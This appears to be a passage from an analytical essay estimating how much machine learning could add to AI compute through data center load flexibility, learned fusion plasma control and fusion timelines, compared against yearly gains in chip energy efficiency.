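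Stopping a run can cut a site's load deeply but not completely, because idle equipment still draws 20–25% of full power, according to Mughees and colleagues. A site that must stop drawing from the grid in the record hour therefore has to switch its machines off or power them from another source. Power can also drop within seconds when a run stops, so the utilities in Phoenix insisted on a gradual change.

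### Twenty-two hours against a year

Even an inefficient pause costs little compared with a late grid connection. The hardware and buildings of a 1 GW data center cost $6 billion a year, or about $685,000 an hour, whether or not they run. The table applies that hourly cost to the 0.25% case. The third row assumes that the site stops completely whenever the grid needs any cut, and takes an hour to restart after each of about 50 interruptions.

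| What happens at a 1 GW site | Hours lost per year | Compute lost | Cost of idle hardware and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cuts exactly what the grid needs | 22 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $15 million |
| It stops completely in all 85 hours | 85 | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $58 million |
| It also needs an hour to restart each time | 135 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $92 million |
| It opens a year late | 8,760 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | $6 billion |

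By this measure, the third row's losses would take 65 years to match the loss from one year of delay. The hours are averages, and extreme weather would push them higher in some years, but the margin is large enough to cover that.

The last row is an upper limit, because the company could delay its chip orders, use the chips elsewhere or build a private gas plant. If it built the plant, flexibility would still save it money but would add little computing.

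Lost sales are a larger cost for a site that serves users. At Anthropic's estimated $34 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, losing 22 hours of sales a year would cost $85 million per gigawatt, and losing 135 hours would cost about $520 million.

### Batteries and generators

A data center can also switch from the grid to its own power supply without slowing any job. Works in Progress puts the cost of large batteries that last four hours, more than twice as long as the average cut, at $1,300 per kilowatt. Covering a 1 GW site would cost $1.3 billion, about 4% of the price of the data center and roughly a quarter of the price of a private gas plant.

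In the table's first three rows, idle hardware costs between $75 million and $460 million over five years, so a company that only trains models should prefer to pause training. A company that serves users and would have to stop completely could lose $2.6 billion in sales over the same period, so it would do better to buy the battery.

Most data centers already have backup generators, although air-quality rules often limit their use. On July 22, 2026, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused data centers there to switch about 3.9 GW to backup supplies. Backup equipment can evidently take gigawatts off the grid while the computers it protects keep running. But nobody had requested this cut, and it left the grid with too much generation, which raised its frequency. A useful cut has to start when the grid operator wants it and end gradually.

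### Rules in late 2026

Whether data centers that can cut their load get connected faster depends on rules that US regulators were still writing at the end of 2026. On June 18, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to defend their rules for large users or propose new ones. *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists flexible service for users who can cut their demand among the five issues FERC raised. The orders gave the Trump administration less than it wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). But FERC's David LaCerte warned that the agency would impose solutions if the operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

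The hardest question is who loses power first in a shortage. PJM wanted authority to cut off large new users that had not arranged generation to match their demand. In October, FERC rejected most of this plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Commissioner David Rosner thinks data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but that state regulators have to make that rule (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). Until they do, PJM can't single out data centers in an emergency.

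All six operators have since filed proposals. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) explains that PJM wants to study large users and new power plants together in one year. PJM would also offer interim and non-firm service to users of 50 MW or more. It has asked for the new services to start in March 2027, but doesn't expect to accept applications for the one-year study until late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. The first results would therefore come around the end of 2028. The other proposals differ on how often a user may face cuts and whether it must bring its own supply, so Holland & Knight advises developers to compare regions.

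FERC's orders don't cover ERCOT, which runs Texas's main grid. In March 2022, ERCOT introduced an interim process for large users that wanted to connect within two years. It proposed to study users as flexible loads if it could reduce their demand. By 2023, more than 750 MW of computing load, mostly cryptocurrency mining, had registered for this kind of control. One mining company cut its demand by up to 95% at peak times, and in one month it earned more from these cuts than from mining.

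The economists Makholm and Olive doubt that FERC's approach will work, partly because they don't consider the grid operators neutral, according to Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (2026). They expect data centers to keep finding ways around the queue, including off-grid power.

### The part that depends on AI

Cryptocurrency miners can cut their load without AI because their machines work independently and no user is waiting for an answer. A company with a single large training run could also use a simple rule, such as lowering every chip's power limit by the same amount. Learned software helps most at a data center with many customers, where it can find the jobs least harmed by slowing down. But a scheduler that predicts how training jobs behave may not count as physics-restricted AI.

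If data centers used a quarter of the 76 GW by 2030, they would gain 19 GW. If machine learning accounted for a tenth of that, it would add about 2 GW, twice the estimate for all grid software. The quarter and the tenth are both guesses. The first depends mainly on local power lines and regulators, and the second could be close to zero if companies prefer batteries. Where the utility later builds the upgrade anyway, the gain would last only a few years. In each year the gain lasts, 2 GW could provide up to 4 × 10^28 FLOP, if the chips would otherwise have gone unused.

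## Machine learning and fusion plasma control

Load flexibility makes fuller use of existing power plants, whereas fusion would add new ones. Learned controllers have had some of their most impressive laboratory results in fusion research, but no fusion machine has yet produced more electricity than it consumed.

### Hot, dense and well insulated

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at high speed. This requires temperatures above 100 million °C, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*. At these temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons.

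The plasma must also be dense enough for its nuclei to collide often, and it must keep its heat long enough for many of them to fuse. Physicists combine the three requirements into one number:

**triple product = density × temperature × energy confinement time**

The energy confinement time is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat escapes, so it measures how well insulated the plasma is. A deuterium-tritium plasma that keeps itself hot could have 10^20 nuclei per cubic meter (about 250,000 times thinner than air), a temperature of 170 million °C and a confinement time of two seconds. With a confinement time of one second, it would need about twice the density at the same temperature.

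A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines plasma with magnetic fields. Charged particles spiral along the field lines, which keeps most of them away from the walls. The maximum pressure the field can hold rises with the square of its strength, and fusion power rises with the square of the pressure, so doubling the field strength allows up to 16 times as much power from the same volume.

### Energy gain

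The usual measure of progress is the energy gain:

**Q = fusion power / power used to heat the plasma**

In a deuterium-tritium reaction, a neutron carries off four-fifths of the energy. The rest stays with a helium nucleus, which heats the plasma. The plasma therefore supplies this share of its own heating:

**self-heating share = Q / (Q + 5)**

That is 17% at a Q of 1 and 67% at a Q of 10.

A machine with a Q of 1 is far from being a power plant. Suppose its heaters deliver 100 MW to the plasma, which produces 100 MW of fusion power. A turbine that converts 40% of the combined heat would generate 80 MW of electricity. If the heaters are 50% efficient, they need 200 MW. With these illustrative efficiencies, the machine generates enough electricity to run its heaters only when Q reaches 4. At a Q of 10, it has 240 MW left for magnets, pumps and customers.

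Shankland (2026) explains in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that only the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, has passed a Q of 1. He writes for Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a Massachusetts company that is building SPARC, a tokamak designed for a Q above 10. ITER's seven members, including the European Union, China and the United States, are building a much larger tokamak in France and aim for a Q of at least 10.

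### Why milliseconds matter

A plasma that is taller than it is wide holds its heat better, so most modern tokamaks stretch it vertically. The magnetic forces that stretch the plasma also make it unstable. If it drifts upward, they pull it further up, and the pull grows with the distance. If the drift doubled every two milliseconds, a displacement of one millimeter would grow to 13 centimeters in 14 milliseconds. A person couldn't notice the drift in that time, so a computer has to correct it.

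Other instabilities begin inside the plasma. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect in a pattern that lets heat leak outward. This can end in a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement that subjects the machine to heat and strong magnetic forces within milliseconds. *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (Wang, So and colleagues, 2024) calls disruptions a major economic risk. A research tokamak can usually stop for repairs, but a power plant earns nothing while it is closed.

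Engineers have controlled tokamaks for decades without machine learning. Sensors around the vessel measure the magnetic field, and a program reconstructs the plasma's position and shape from the readings. Separate controllers compare the position and shape with their targets and adjust the voltages on the coils. The method works well, but a new plasma shape can require a lot of design work.

### The Swiss experiment

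The best-known attempt to replace this arrangement took place at TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Degrave and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained one neural network to do the whole job. The network took 92 magnetic and electrical measurements as input and set the voltages for 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

The network learned entirely in a simulator, which calculated how the coils and the plasma would affect each other. It tried different voltages and received a reward for keeping the plasma's position, shape and current close to the target. A second, larger network helped it learn by estimating how much reward would follow from each action. Only the smaller network had to run on the real machine, where speed mattered, and it did no further learning there.

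The network produced several plasma shapes in the TCV tokamak, including a conventional tall plasma, one with a cross-section like a backward D, and a "snowflake", which spreads escaping heat over more places on the wall. It also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

Engineers could now specify the plasma they wanted, and the network would determine how to produce it. But TCV had produced snowflake plasmas under ordinary control since 2009, so most of the gain was in reduced design effort.

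Tracey and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* that the method had limited accuracy, left errors that persisted once the plasma had settled, and needed long training for each new task. They improved the network and its training, which made the plasma shape up to 65% more accurate in simulation, and then tested the new controllers on TCV. They describe their results as pointing the way to routine use, which suggests that the method wasn't yet used routinely.

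### Steering away from a tear

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo et al., 2024) describes work on a harder problem at DIII-D, the US national tokamak in San Diego. The researchers trained one network on past experiments to estimate the risk of a tearing instability from the plasma's temperature, density, rotation and magnetic field. They trained a second network to adjust the heating beams and the plasma's shape, rewarding it more for higher pressure as long as the predicted risk stayed below a threshold and penalizing it when the risk exceeded that threshold.

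On the real machine, the controller kept the pressure high and avoided a tear, while the plasma in a comparison discharge with preset controls tore and then disrupted. Princeton University, where several of the researchers worked, reported a warning time of up to 300 milliseconds. That is long enough to change the heating or the plasma's shape, which respond more slowly than the coil voltages.

The published evidence comes from a handful of discharges on one tokamak. It shows that the approach can work, but doesn't give a failure rate. If a plant ran 1,000 pulses a year, all of which would disrupt without the controller, and the controller prevented 99% of those disruptions, the plant would still have ten a year.

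### Controllers in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning has since controlled the magnets at DIII-D too. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes controllers that compute commands directly from measurements, without first reconstructing the plasma's shape. The controllers reached the target values in the first discharge without further tuning, and kept working through sudden changes in the plasma. Success depended heavily on the simulator used for training, which had to reproduce changes in quantities such as temperature and pressure as well as the magnetic field.

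Learned controllers can also get such results without reinforcement learning. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes precise plasma shaping at TCV with one such controller. The Grad-Shafranov equation describes the balance between the plasma's pressure and magnetic forces, and engineers use it to calculate the shape that a given set of currents will produce. Solving it in reverse gives the currents for a desired shape. In simulation, a single network handled many shapes and adapted in real time. The same approach might allow accurate control without magnetic sensors inside the vessel, which would suit a power plant because neutrons damage such sensors.

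Chinese machines are catching up. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites 2026 work on keeping the plasma's shape steady through large disturbances on EAST, a tokamak in Hefei, and on magnetic control of the EXL-50U, owned by the energy company ENN. Some of this work is still in simulation. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) addresses the most urgent control task, holding the plasma at the right height.

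None of these tokamaks runs on deuterium and tritium, so learned controllers have not yet been tested on a plasma that supplies most of its own heat. Such a plasma is harder to control because the beams and other external heaters, which an operator can turn down, supply only a third of the heating at a Q of 10.

SPARC is meant to reach that condition. Its operators will have to lower the plasma's current gradually at the end of each pulse, because a plasma can disrupt during shutdown. Wang and colleagues trained a controller for this task on a model that combines physics with machine learning, then tested it in a more detailed simulator, where it lowered the current without breaking the chosen limits. They suggest that it could prepare a library of shutdown plans for engineers to check before using any of them. That seems sensible for a machine where one bad decision could be very expensive,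 although it gives up some of the benefit of reacting in real time.

### TORAX and SPARC

In October 2025 Google DeepMind and CFS announced that they would work together on SPARC to simulate the plasma, search for good operating plans, and control the plasma in real time. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is an investor in CFS and has agreed to buy its electricity, as Energy Central notes, so DeepMind isn't a neutral judge of the project.

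The simulation uses TORAX, an open-source program that Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2024), in *TORAX*, describe. It divides the plasma into nested layers and calculates how four things change over time: the heat of the nuclei, the heat of the electrons, the density of particles and the electric current. For the heat in one layer, the calculation is roughly:

**change in heat = heat flowing in − heat flowing out + heating − radiation**

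The flows are the hardest part to predict, because small-scale turbulence carries much of the heat. Detailed turbulence models are slow to run, so TORAX can instead use neural networks that approximate them.

TORAX is also differentiable, which means it can calculate how its result would change with each input. Suppose a plan has 50 settings, such as the heating power at different times. An ordinary simulator would need 51 runs to measure the effect of changing each one slightly. A differentiable program can calculate all 50 effects with roughly as much computation as a few runs. An optimizer then changes every setting in the direction that improves the result and repeats the calculation.

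SPARC's operators have many choices to make, including how fast to raise the currents in different magnets, when to switch on the radio-frequency heating and how to inject fuel. According to Shankland, they could reach a Q above 1 by running the magnets at their full 12.2 tesla with the plasma in a relaxed state called L-mode. They could also use a weaker field with the plasma in H-mode, in which the edge stays hotter and the pressure is higher. A simulator can compare such plans without putting the machine at risk.

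TORAX's predictions are only as accurate as the physics it models. Citrin and colleagues found that it agreed with RAPTOR, an established simulator, but both could still be wrong about a plasma that nobody has yet produced. *TokaGrad* (2026), which presents a competing simulator, had to limit its comparison with TORAX to L-mode because TORAX doesn't yet have the same treatment of the change to H-mode and of the hot edge. More generally, ITER's *Fusion future* notes that fusion data are scarce and expensive, and that the new machines will operate in conditions that no earlier machine has reached.

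Real-time control is further off. Energy Central reports that DeepMind's tools could later help stabilize SPARC and the plants that follow. DeepMind has also mentioned AlphaEvolve, a program that improves computer code, as a way to search for operating plans. AlphaEvolve relies on large language models, so using it would fall outside physics-restricted AI, unlike TORAX and the controllers tested so far.

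### The rest of the power plant

Even with perfect plasma control, most of a power plant would still have to be built. CFS plans to follow SPARC with a plant called ARC, which it expects to produce about 1.1 GW of fusion power and deliver 400 MW of electricity to the grid (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026).

Neutrons will carry about 880 MW of that fusion power into the surrounding structure. They knock atoms out of place, which can make metals swell and become brittle. Engineers can test samples in fission reactors, but fusion neutrons have much more energy, and no facility yet produces enough of them to reproduce years of exposure inside a plant. ITER's leaders changed the planned wall material from beryllium to tungsten, and Nuclear Engineering International says the change added large costs but should prevent damage in early high-power tests.

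Fuel is another difficulty. A plant producing 1.1 GW of fusion power would consume about 62 kg of tritium in a year at full power. The world's civilian stock is usually estimated at 25–30 kg, and because tritium has a half-life of 12 years, about 5.6% of it decays each year. A plant therefore has to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. Since some neutrons miss the lithium, the plant also needs a material such as beryllium or lead that releases extra ones. Troy Carter, who directs the fusion division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that the industry has yet to address tritium breeding seriously.

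At ARC, helium nuclei will deposit about 220 MW of heat in the plasma, and the plant has to remove it without melting the small area of wall where escaping plasma lands. Control can help by moving the contact point around or by producing plasma shapes such as the snowflake. CFS has published peer-reviewed papers on ARC's heat exhaust and disruptions, and expects data from SPARC to settle some of the open questions.

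Magnets used to be the main worry about SPARC. Shankland reports that plasma physicists who reviewed the early design thought it would reach a Q above 1 if CFS could build the magnets. The company has since tested 13 of the large magnets that surround the plasma and found them nearly identical. It still has to make enough of them for power plants at an acceptable price.

Nobody knows what a fusion plant will cost. Investors have put $4 billion into CFS so far, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. If the first ARC cost that much, it would come to $10 billion per gigawatt, about twice what Holbrook and colleagues estimate for a private gas plant, excluding fuel. ITER, which won't generate electricity, had an estimated cost of about €15 billion by 2010, according to Physics World.

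Fusion machines are easier to license than fission reactors, at least in the United States, where regulators treat them like particle accelerators. Paleja (2026), in *US company gets approval to build the world’s first fusion power plant*, reports that Helion received two licenses from Washington State in June, as well as an agreement to connect its plant to the grid.

AI could help with several of these problems, but mainly by reducing the number of designs that people have to build.

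| Obstacle | Where AI could help | What only building and testing can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron damage | Choosing alloys to test | How they hold up after years of fusion neutrons |
| Tritium | Designing the lithium layer | Whether a plant recovers enough fuel |
| Heat exhaust | Steering and shaping the plasma | How long the wall lasts |
| Magnets | Spotting faults in manufacturing | Whether factories can make enough of them |
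| Cost | Comparing plant designs | What construction and repairs really cost |
| Licensing | Preparing safety calculations | Whether regulators and neighbors accept the plant |

### Dates, then and now

In 2021 CFS expected SPARC to reach a Q above 1 in 2025. By January 2026 the machine was about 70% complete and the company's marketing chief expected to turn it on in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The 'Power Move'* (2026). It was about 80% complete in July, when chief executive Bob Mumgaard declined to update the start date. Shankland wrote in August that it would start in the coming months. However, its first plasma will be a low-power test, and reaching a Q above 1 will take longer.

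| Machine | Milestone | Earlier date | Date in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Q above 1 | 2025 | After startup, which CFS expects by 2027 |
| ARC | 400 MW to the grid | About 2033 | Early 2030s |
| Helion's Polaris | Net electricity | 2024 | No date |
| Helion's Orion | 50 MW for Microsoft | 2029 | 2029 or 2030 |
| ITER | Start of operation | 2016 | 2034 |
| ITER | Deuterium-tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 |

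ARC is the only one of these machines whose target date hasn't slipped, probably because it is still years away. When CFS started in 2018, it and MIT hoped to have a working plant within 15 years. CFS now plans to build the first ARC plant in Chesterfield County, Virginia. Google has agreed to buy 200 MW, half of the plant's output, and the Italian energy company Eni will also buy power. CFS began building SPARC in 2021 and may need about six years to finish it. To have ARC running by 2033, CFS would have to build a complete power plant in about the same time, and start before SPARC has produced many results.

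Helion's date is the earliest and the most doubtful. TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion* reported that in 2023 the company expected to open a plant for Microsoft in 2028 and reach 50 MW after a one-year ramp-up. Chief executive David Kirtley told Fortune (2026) in February that the first electricity would still reach the grid in 2028. But Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company had removed the promise of electricity by 2028 from its website, which now refers only to "initial operations". A Helion executive said over the summer that the plant certainly wouldn't reach 50 MW in 2028. The contract requires the plant, called Orion, to be connected and operating by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether Orion must supply any power by then.

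Helion has also lowered its goal for Polaris, its latest prototype, from producing net electricity to producing some electricity from fusion, which a machine could do while consuming far more than it produced. Polaris has reached 150 million °C. The company needs 250–300 million °C for commercial operation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?*.

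ITER's planned start slipped from 2016 to 2019, 2020, 2025 and then 2034, but the goal for that start also changed. Under the previous plan, ITER would have run a brief test at 100,000 amperes, followed by years of further assembly. The new plan begins with research on a more complete machine at up to 15 million amperes, so World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* warns against comparing the dates directly. The four-year delay to deuterium-tritium operation is a better measure of the latest slip.

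By July 2026, workers had installed six of the nine large sections of the reactor's core, nearly six months ahead of schedule, according to 24 Kanal's Ukrainian news report *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. The last section had taken 16 years to manufacture. The dates for operation haven't changed.

### Developers and independent physicists

Independent estimates are later than the developers' and less precise. Carter led a 2021 report for the US Department of Energy that set 2040 as the target for a first pilot plant. He now thinks one is feasible in the 2030s, though no company can build one alone. Scientific American says it is uncertain whether fusion can contribute meaningfully to the grid in that decade. The World Economic Forum's *How AI will help get fusion from lab to grid* (2025) is more hopeful and says fusion could begin supplying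 national grids in the 2030s. Both views would be consistent with a small pilot plant that starts supplying a grid in 2038, because its contribution would be minor.

Helion's critics doubt the physics as well as the schedule. The company fires two rings of plasma at each other and compresses them when they merge. It plans to recover electricity directly from the expanding plasma, without a steam turbine. John Slough, whose research led to Helion, thinks the violent collision will destroy the magnetic field that holds the plasma together. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas told Neuhauser that the company's assumptions seem wrong by orders of magnitude, although he called himself a pessimist about all fusion companies. Karl Lackner of Germany's Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics and his colleagues dispute a claim that the nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them.

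Helion replies that its pulses are too short for many instabilities to grow or for the nuclei to lose their extra heat. It also says it can recover energy more efficiently than older estimates assume. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, because the company publishes very little peer-reviewed data on its plasma.

CFS is easier to assess because it has published more and uses a better-understood design. Its claim that SPARC will reach a Q above 1 seems credible. Its date for ARC requires a new machine, a new fuel cycle and a new supply chain to work almost at the first attempt. The late 2030s seem more likely than the early 2030s.

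### How much sooner because of machine learning

Developers expect AI to save a lot of time. In January 2026 Mumgaard announced a virtual copy of SPARC, built with technology from Nvidia and Siemens, that would "compress years of manual experimentation into weeks of virtual optimization". The claim, reported in Power Magazine's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy*, could be true of some experiments, especially those that compare many settings. But the virtual copy has to match the real machine before engineers can rely on it, and SPARC hasn't run yet.

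The history of these projects so far favors the skeptics. CFS published the physics of SPARC in 2020, five years before its agreement with DeepMind. Shankland lists experienced staff, a cautious design, working magnets, computer models backed by data and several routes to the goal as reasons for confidence, but does not include learned control. Even CFS's marketing chief, who credits AI with some of the recent progress, told the Los Angeles Times that advances in materials mattered most.

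ITER's delays had little to do with plasma control. In a presentation, Alain Becoulet of ITER attributed them to late deliveries, poor quality, issues with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. Better software might have found some manufacturing faults earlier.

Helion gains least from the tokamak experiments because each of its pulses lasts a fraction of a millisecond. A controller as fast as the one at TCV could act only a few times before the pulse ended. Machine learning might still help Helion choose settings between pulses.

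SPARC's first pulse depends on assembly, so machine learning has probably not brought it forward. Machine learning could reduce the number of pulses needed to reach a Q above 1, which might save a few months. It could save more time on ARC. If CFS needs two years of experiments on SPARC to settle ARC's design, and better simulation and control halve that time, the experiments would end a year sooner. ARC would be finished less than a year sooner, however, because CFS is developing it in parallel and would still have to wait for permits and construction.

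| Milestone | Time saved by machine learning |
|---|---|
| SPARC's first plasma | Close to zero |
| SPARC's Q above 1 | 0–3 months |
| First electricity from ARC | 0–12 months |
| 50 MW from Helion's Orion | Close to zero |
| ITER's start of operation | Close to zero |

These are rough judgments. The estimate for ARC would be much too low if learned controllers could prevent disruptions in a plasma that mostly heats itself and ordinary ones could not. Whether tokamak power plants work at all might then depend on machine learning. This is possible, given the experiments at DIII-D, but nobody will know until SPARC or ITER has produced such a plasma.

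If machine learning brings ARC forward by six months, Google gets 200 MW six months earlier, in the 2030s. The extra energy would support about 2 × 10^27 FLOP on today's chips, provided that Google had chips ready to use it.

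## How the energy gains compare with better chips

Better chips let a data center do more computing per megawatt, whichever power plant supplies it. Operations per joule have grown by roughly 40% a year. Machine learning might bring ARC forward by six months, and at that rate chips would become about 18% more efficient in the same time. The argument's fifth premise holds only if an energy advance is large enough or early enough to matter compared with that progress.

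### The trend in operations per joule

The 40% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which tracked the leading AI chips. EPRI cites the same rate for nine widely used chips, with a confidence interval of 30–60%. It contrasts this with a slower rate of 26% from a study of 47 chips released between 2010 and 2023. The larger sample gives a statistically firmer estimate, but it includes many chips that no frontier developer would use.

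EPRI averaged the two rates to get 33% a year. Its higher figure of 52% assumes that developers will also move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers over five years, which would double efficiency once more:

**1.33 × 2^(1/5) ≈ 1.53**

EPRI treats 33% and 52% as two plausible scenarios, and the true rate could fall outside them.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40% figure but also says that efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Its example is closer to the lower rate, since Nvidia's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, a gain of 32% a year. The calculations below use 40%. At 30%, chip progress would take more than a quarter longer to match each energy gain.

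Newer chips do more operations per joule for several reasons. Smaller transistors need less energy to switch. Arithmetic with fewer bits needs simpler circuits, and as a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. Moving data also takes energy, so designers package memory close to the processor. Vahdat explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google puts the network connection on the same chip as the processor for this reason. TPUs are the AI chips that Google designs for its own data centers.

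### Rubin against the trend

Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, went on sale in 2026, about two years after the B200. The table compares the two chips, using Nvidia's specifications for Rubin's speed and the maximum power reported in *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026).

| | B200 | Rubin at full power |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1,000 W | 2,300 W |
| 8-bit operations per second | 4.5 × 10^15 | 17.5 × 10^15 |
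| 16-bit operations per second | 2.25 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 |
| 8-bit operations per joule | 4.5 trillion | 7.6 trillion |
| 16-bit operations per joule | 2.3 trillion | 1.7 trillion |

In 8-bit format, Rubin does 1.7 times as many operations per joule as the B200, an improvement of 30% a year. Chu and colleagues report that going from a lower power setting of 1,800 W to full power increases a rack's draw by 20% but its performance by much less. Rubin should therefore be more efficient at 1,800 W, with 1.8 to 2.2 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as the B200. That is an improvement of 34–47% a year, which agrees well with the long-run trend.

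In 16-bit format there is no improvement. The H100 from late 2022 managed 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, so even at its efficient setting, Rubin improves on it by at most 12% a year over four years. Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's matrix units only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers because it expects customers to abandon 16-bit arithmetic, so the slow 16-bit progress doesn't prove that chips are reaching physical limits. But it does show how much of the recent trend comes from lower precision, and Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from lowering precision are gone. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Rubin trains twice as fast in 4-bit format as in 8-bit, so developers can get one more doubling if 4-bit training doesn't make their models worse.

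These are also peak rates. Rubin's 8-bit speed is 3.5 times that of the Blackwell chips in GB200 systems, but its memory is only about 2.4 times as fast, at 19.2 terabytes per second in Nvidia's current specification. Nvidia had aimed for 22, and Chu and colleagues expected memory suppliers to fall short. Lower utilization may therefore cancel some of the theoretical gain.

Nvidia's own comparisons are more flattering. It projects that training a certain large model in a month will take a quarter as many Rubin chips as chips of the previous generation. Since each Rubin chip may draw up to 2.3 times as much power, that would be about 1.7 times as much training per joule. Nvidia also advertises a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips. At full power, the chips alone would draw 92 MW, leaving 8 MW for ordinary processors, switches and cooling. The chips would therefore have to run well below full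 power and probably couldn't all reach their advertised speed.

Google's results are similar. Vahdat says the newest TPUs deliver up to twice the performance per watt of the previous generation, and that Google's data centers do six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years ago. That is a gain of 43% a year. Google's PUE was already close to 1.1, so almost all of this improvement must have come from the computing equipment.

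### What made training runs grow

Frontier training compute has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. The sources of that growth multiply, so the way to compare them is to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

**log(compute growth) = log(power growth) + log(efficiency growth) + log(growth in run length)**

With EPRI's figures for compute and power, and 40% a year for efficiency, the split is as follows.

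| Source of growth | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2.2 times | 0.79 | 55% |
| Chip efficiency | 1.4 times | 0.34 | 23% |
| Mainly longer runs | 1.36 times | 0.31 | 22% |
| Training compute | 4.2 times | 1.44 | 100% |

The third row is what remains after accounting for the first two, but it is plausible, since EPRI reports that training runs have lengthened by 26% a year among notable models and by about 50% a year among the ten largest at any time.

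Epoch AI has also split the growth by the number of chips (1.69 times a year), their speed (1.41 times) and training time (1.53 times). The number of chips accounts for about 40% of the total. Faster chips usually draw more power, so part of the growth in speed is also due to electricity. Power's share of past growth is therefore between about 40% and just over half, which makes it the largest contributor by either method.

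Developers bought the extra power they used for training, so the gains from it don't show that an AI that improves the energy supply would be a powerful way to speed up AI. GPT-4 trained on a cluster that drew 22 MW, and Grok 3, two years later, trained on one with a capacity of about 150 MW. xAI supplied the second cluster and its later expansion from the local utility and gas generators, neither of which needed a discovery. The split measures how much developers gained by connecting more megawatts, and a megawatt of coal power would have helped them as much as a megawatt of fusion power. An energy advance adds to training compute only where it supplies electricity that developers couldn't have bought by the same date.

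Chip efficiency is different because it is limited by the best chip anyone has designed. A developer with more money can buy more of those chips, but can't get more operations per joule until someone designs a more efficient one.

Better chips provide more computing per dollar as well as per watt. Epoch AI finds that the two have improved at about the same rate, so the watts needed per dollar spent on chips have stayed roughly flat. If a developer renews its hardware with chips that are 10% better on both measures, it gets 10% more computing for the same money. To use 10% more power, it has to buy 10% more servers, which costs about $2.6 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment it already has.

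Power may account for more of the growth in training compute in future. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs then stop getting longer and efficiency grows 1.4 times a year, power would have to triple each year to keep compute growing 4.2 times a year, and would account for 77% of that growth. If power kept growing only 2.2 times a year, compute would grow about 3.1 times a year.

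### Energy gains in months of chip progress

One way to judge an energy gain is to ask how long chip designers would take to provide the same amount of extra computing:

**years of chip progress = log(1 + energy gain) / log(1 + yearly gain in efficiency)**

Removing all the overhead from cooling and other building loads at a site with a peak PUE of 1.4 would allow 40% more computing. That is the most these savings could ever yield there, and it is a one-time gain equal to one year of chip progress at 40% a year. Cutting peak PUE to 1.28, the best case for learned cooling control, would equal about three months of chip progress. A more typical controller might add 2% more computing on the hottest day, equal to about three weeks.

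Operators can do better than that by lowering their chips' power setting. Suppose Rubin performs 8% better at full power than at a lower setting but uses 20% more electricity. A site at the limit of its connection could then install 20% more racks, run all its racks at the lower setting, and do 11% more computing. This would take 20% more chips, whereas getting the same gain from better cooling would take only 11% more. Chu and colleagues report that several large cloud companies and AI labs already run their chips below full power, partly because power is limited. This is further evidence for the first premise, and it shows how developers get around a power limit without any advance in energy.

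Gains from the grid, load flexibility and fusion have to be compared with the industry as a whole. Ostrovsky projects 100 GW for US AI data centers in 2030. Relative to that, 1 GW from learned grid software equals about 11 days of chip progress, and the 2 GW that machine learning might add through load flexibility equals about three weeks. The full 19 GW that flexible data centers might gain by 2030, with or without AI, equals six months. Even the theoretical 76 GW would equal only 20 months.

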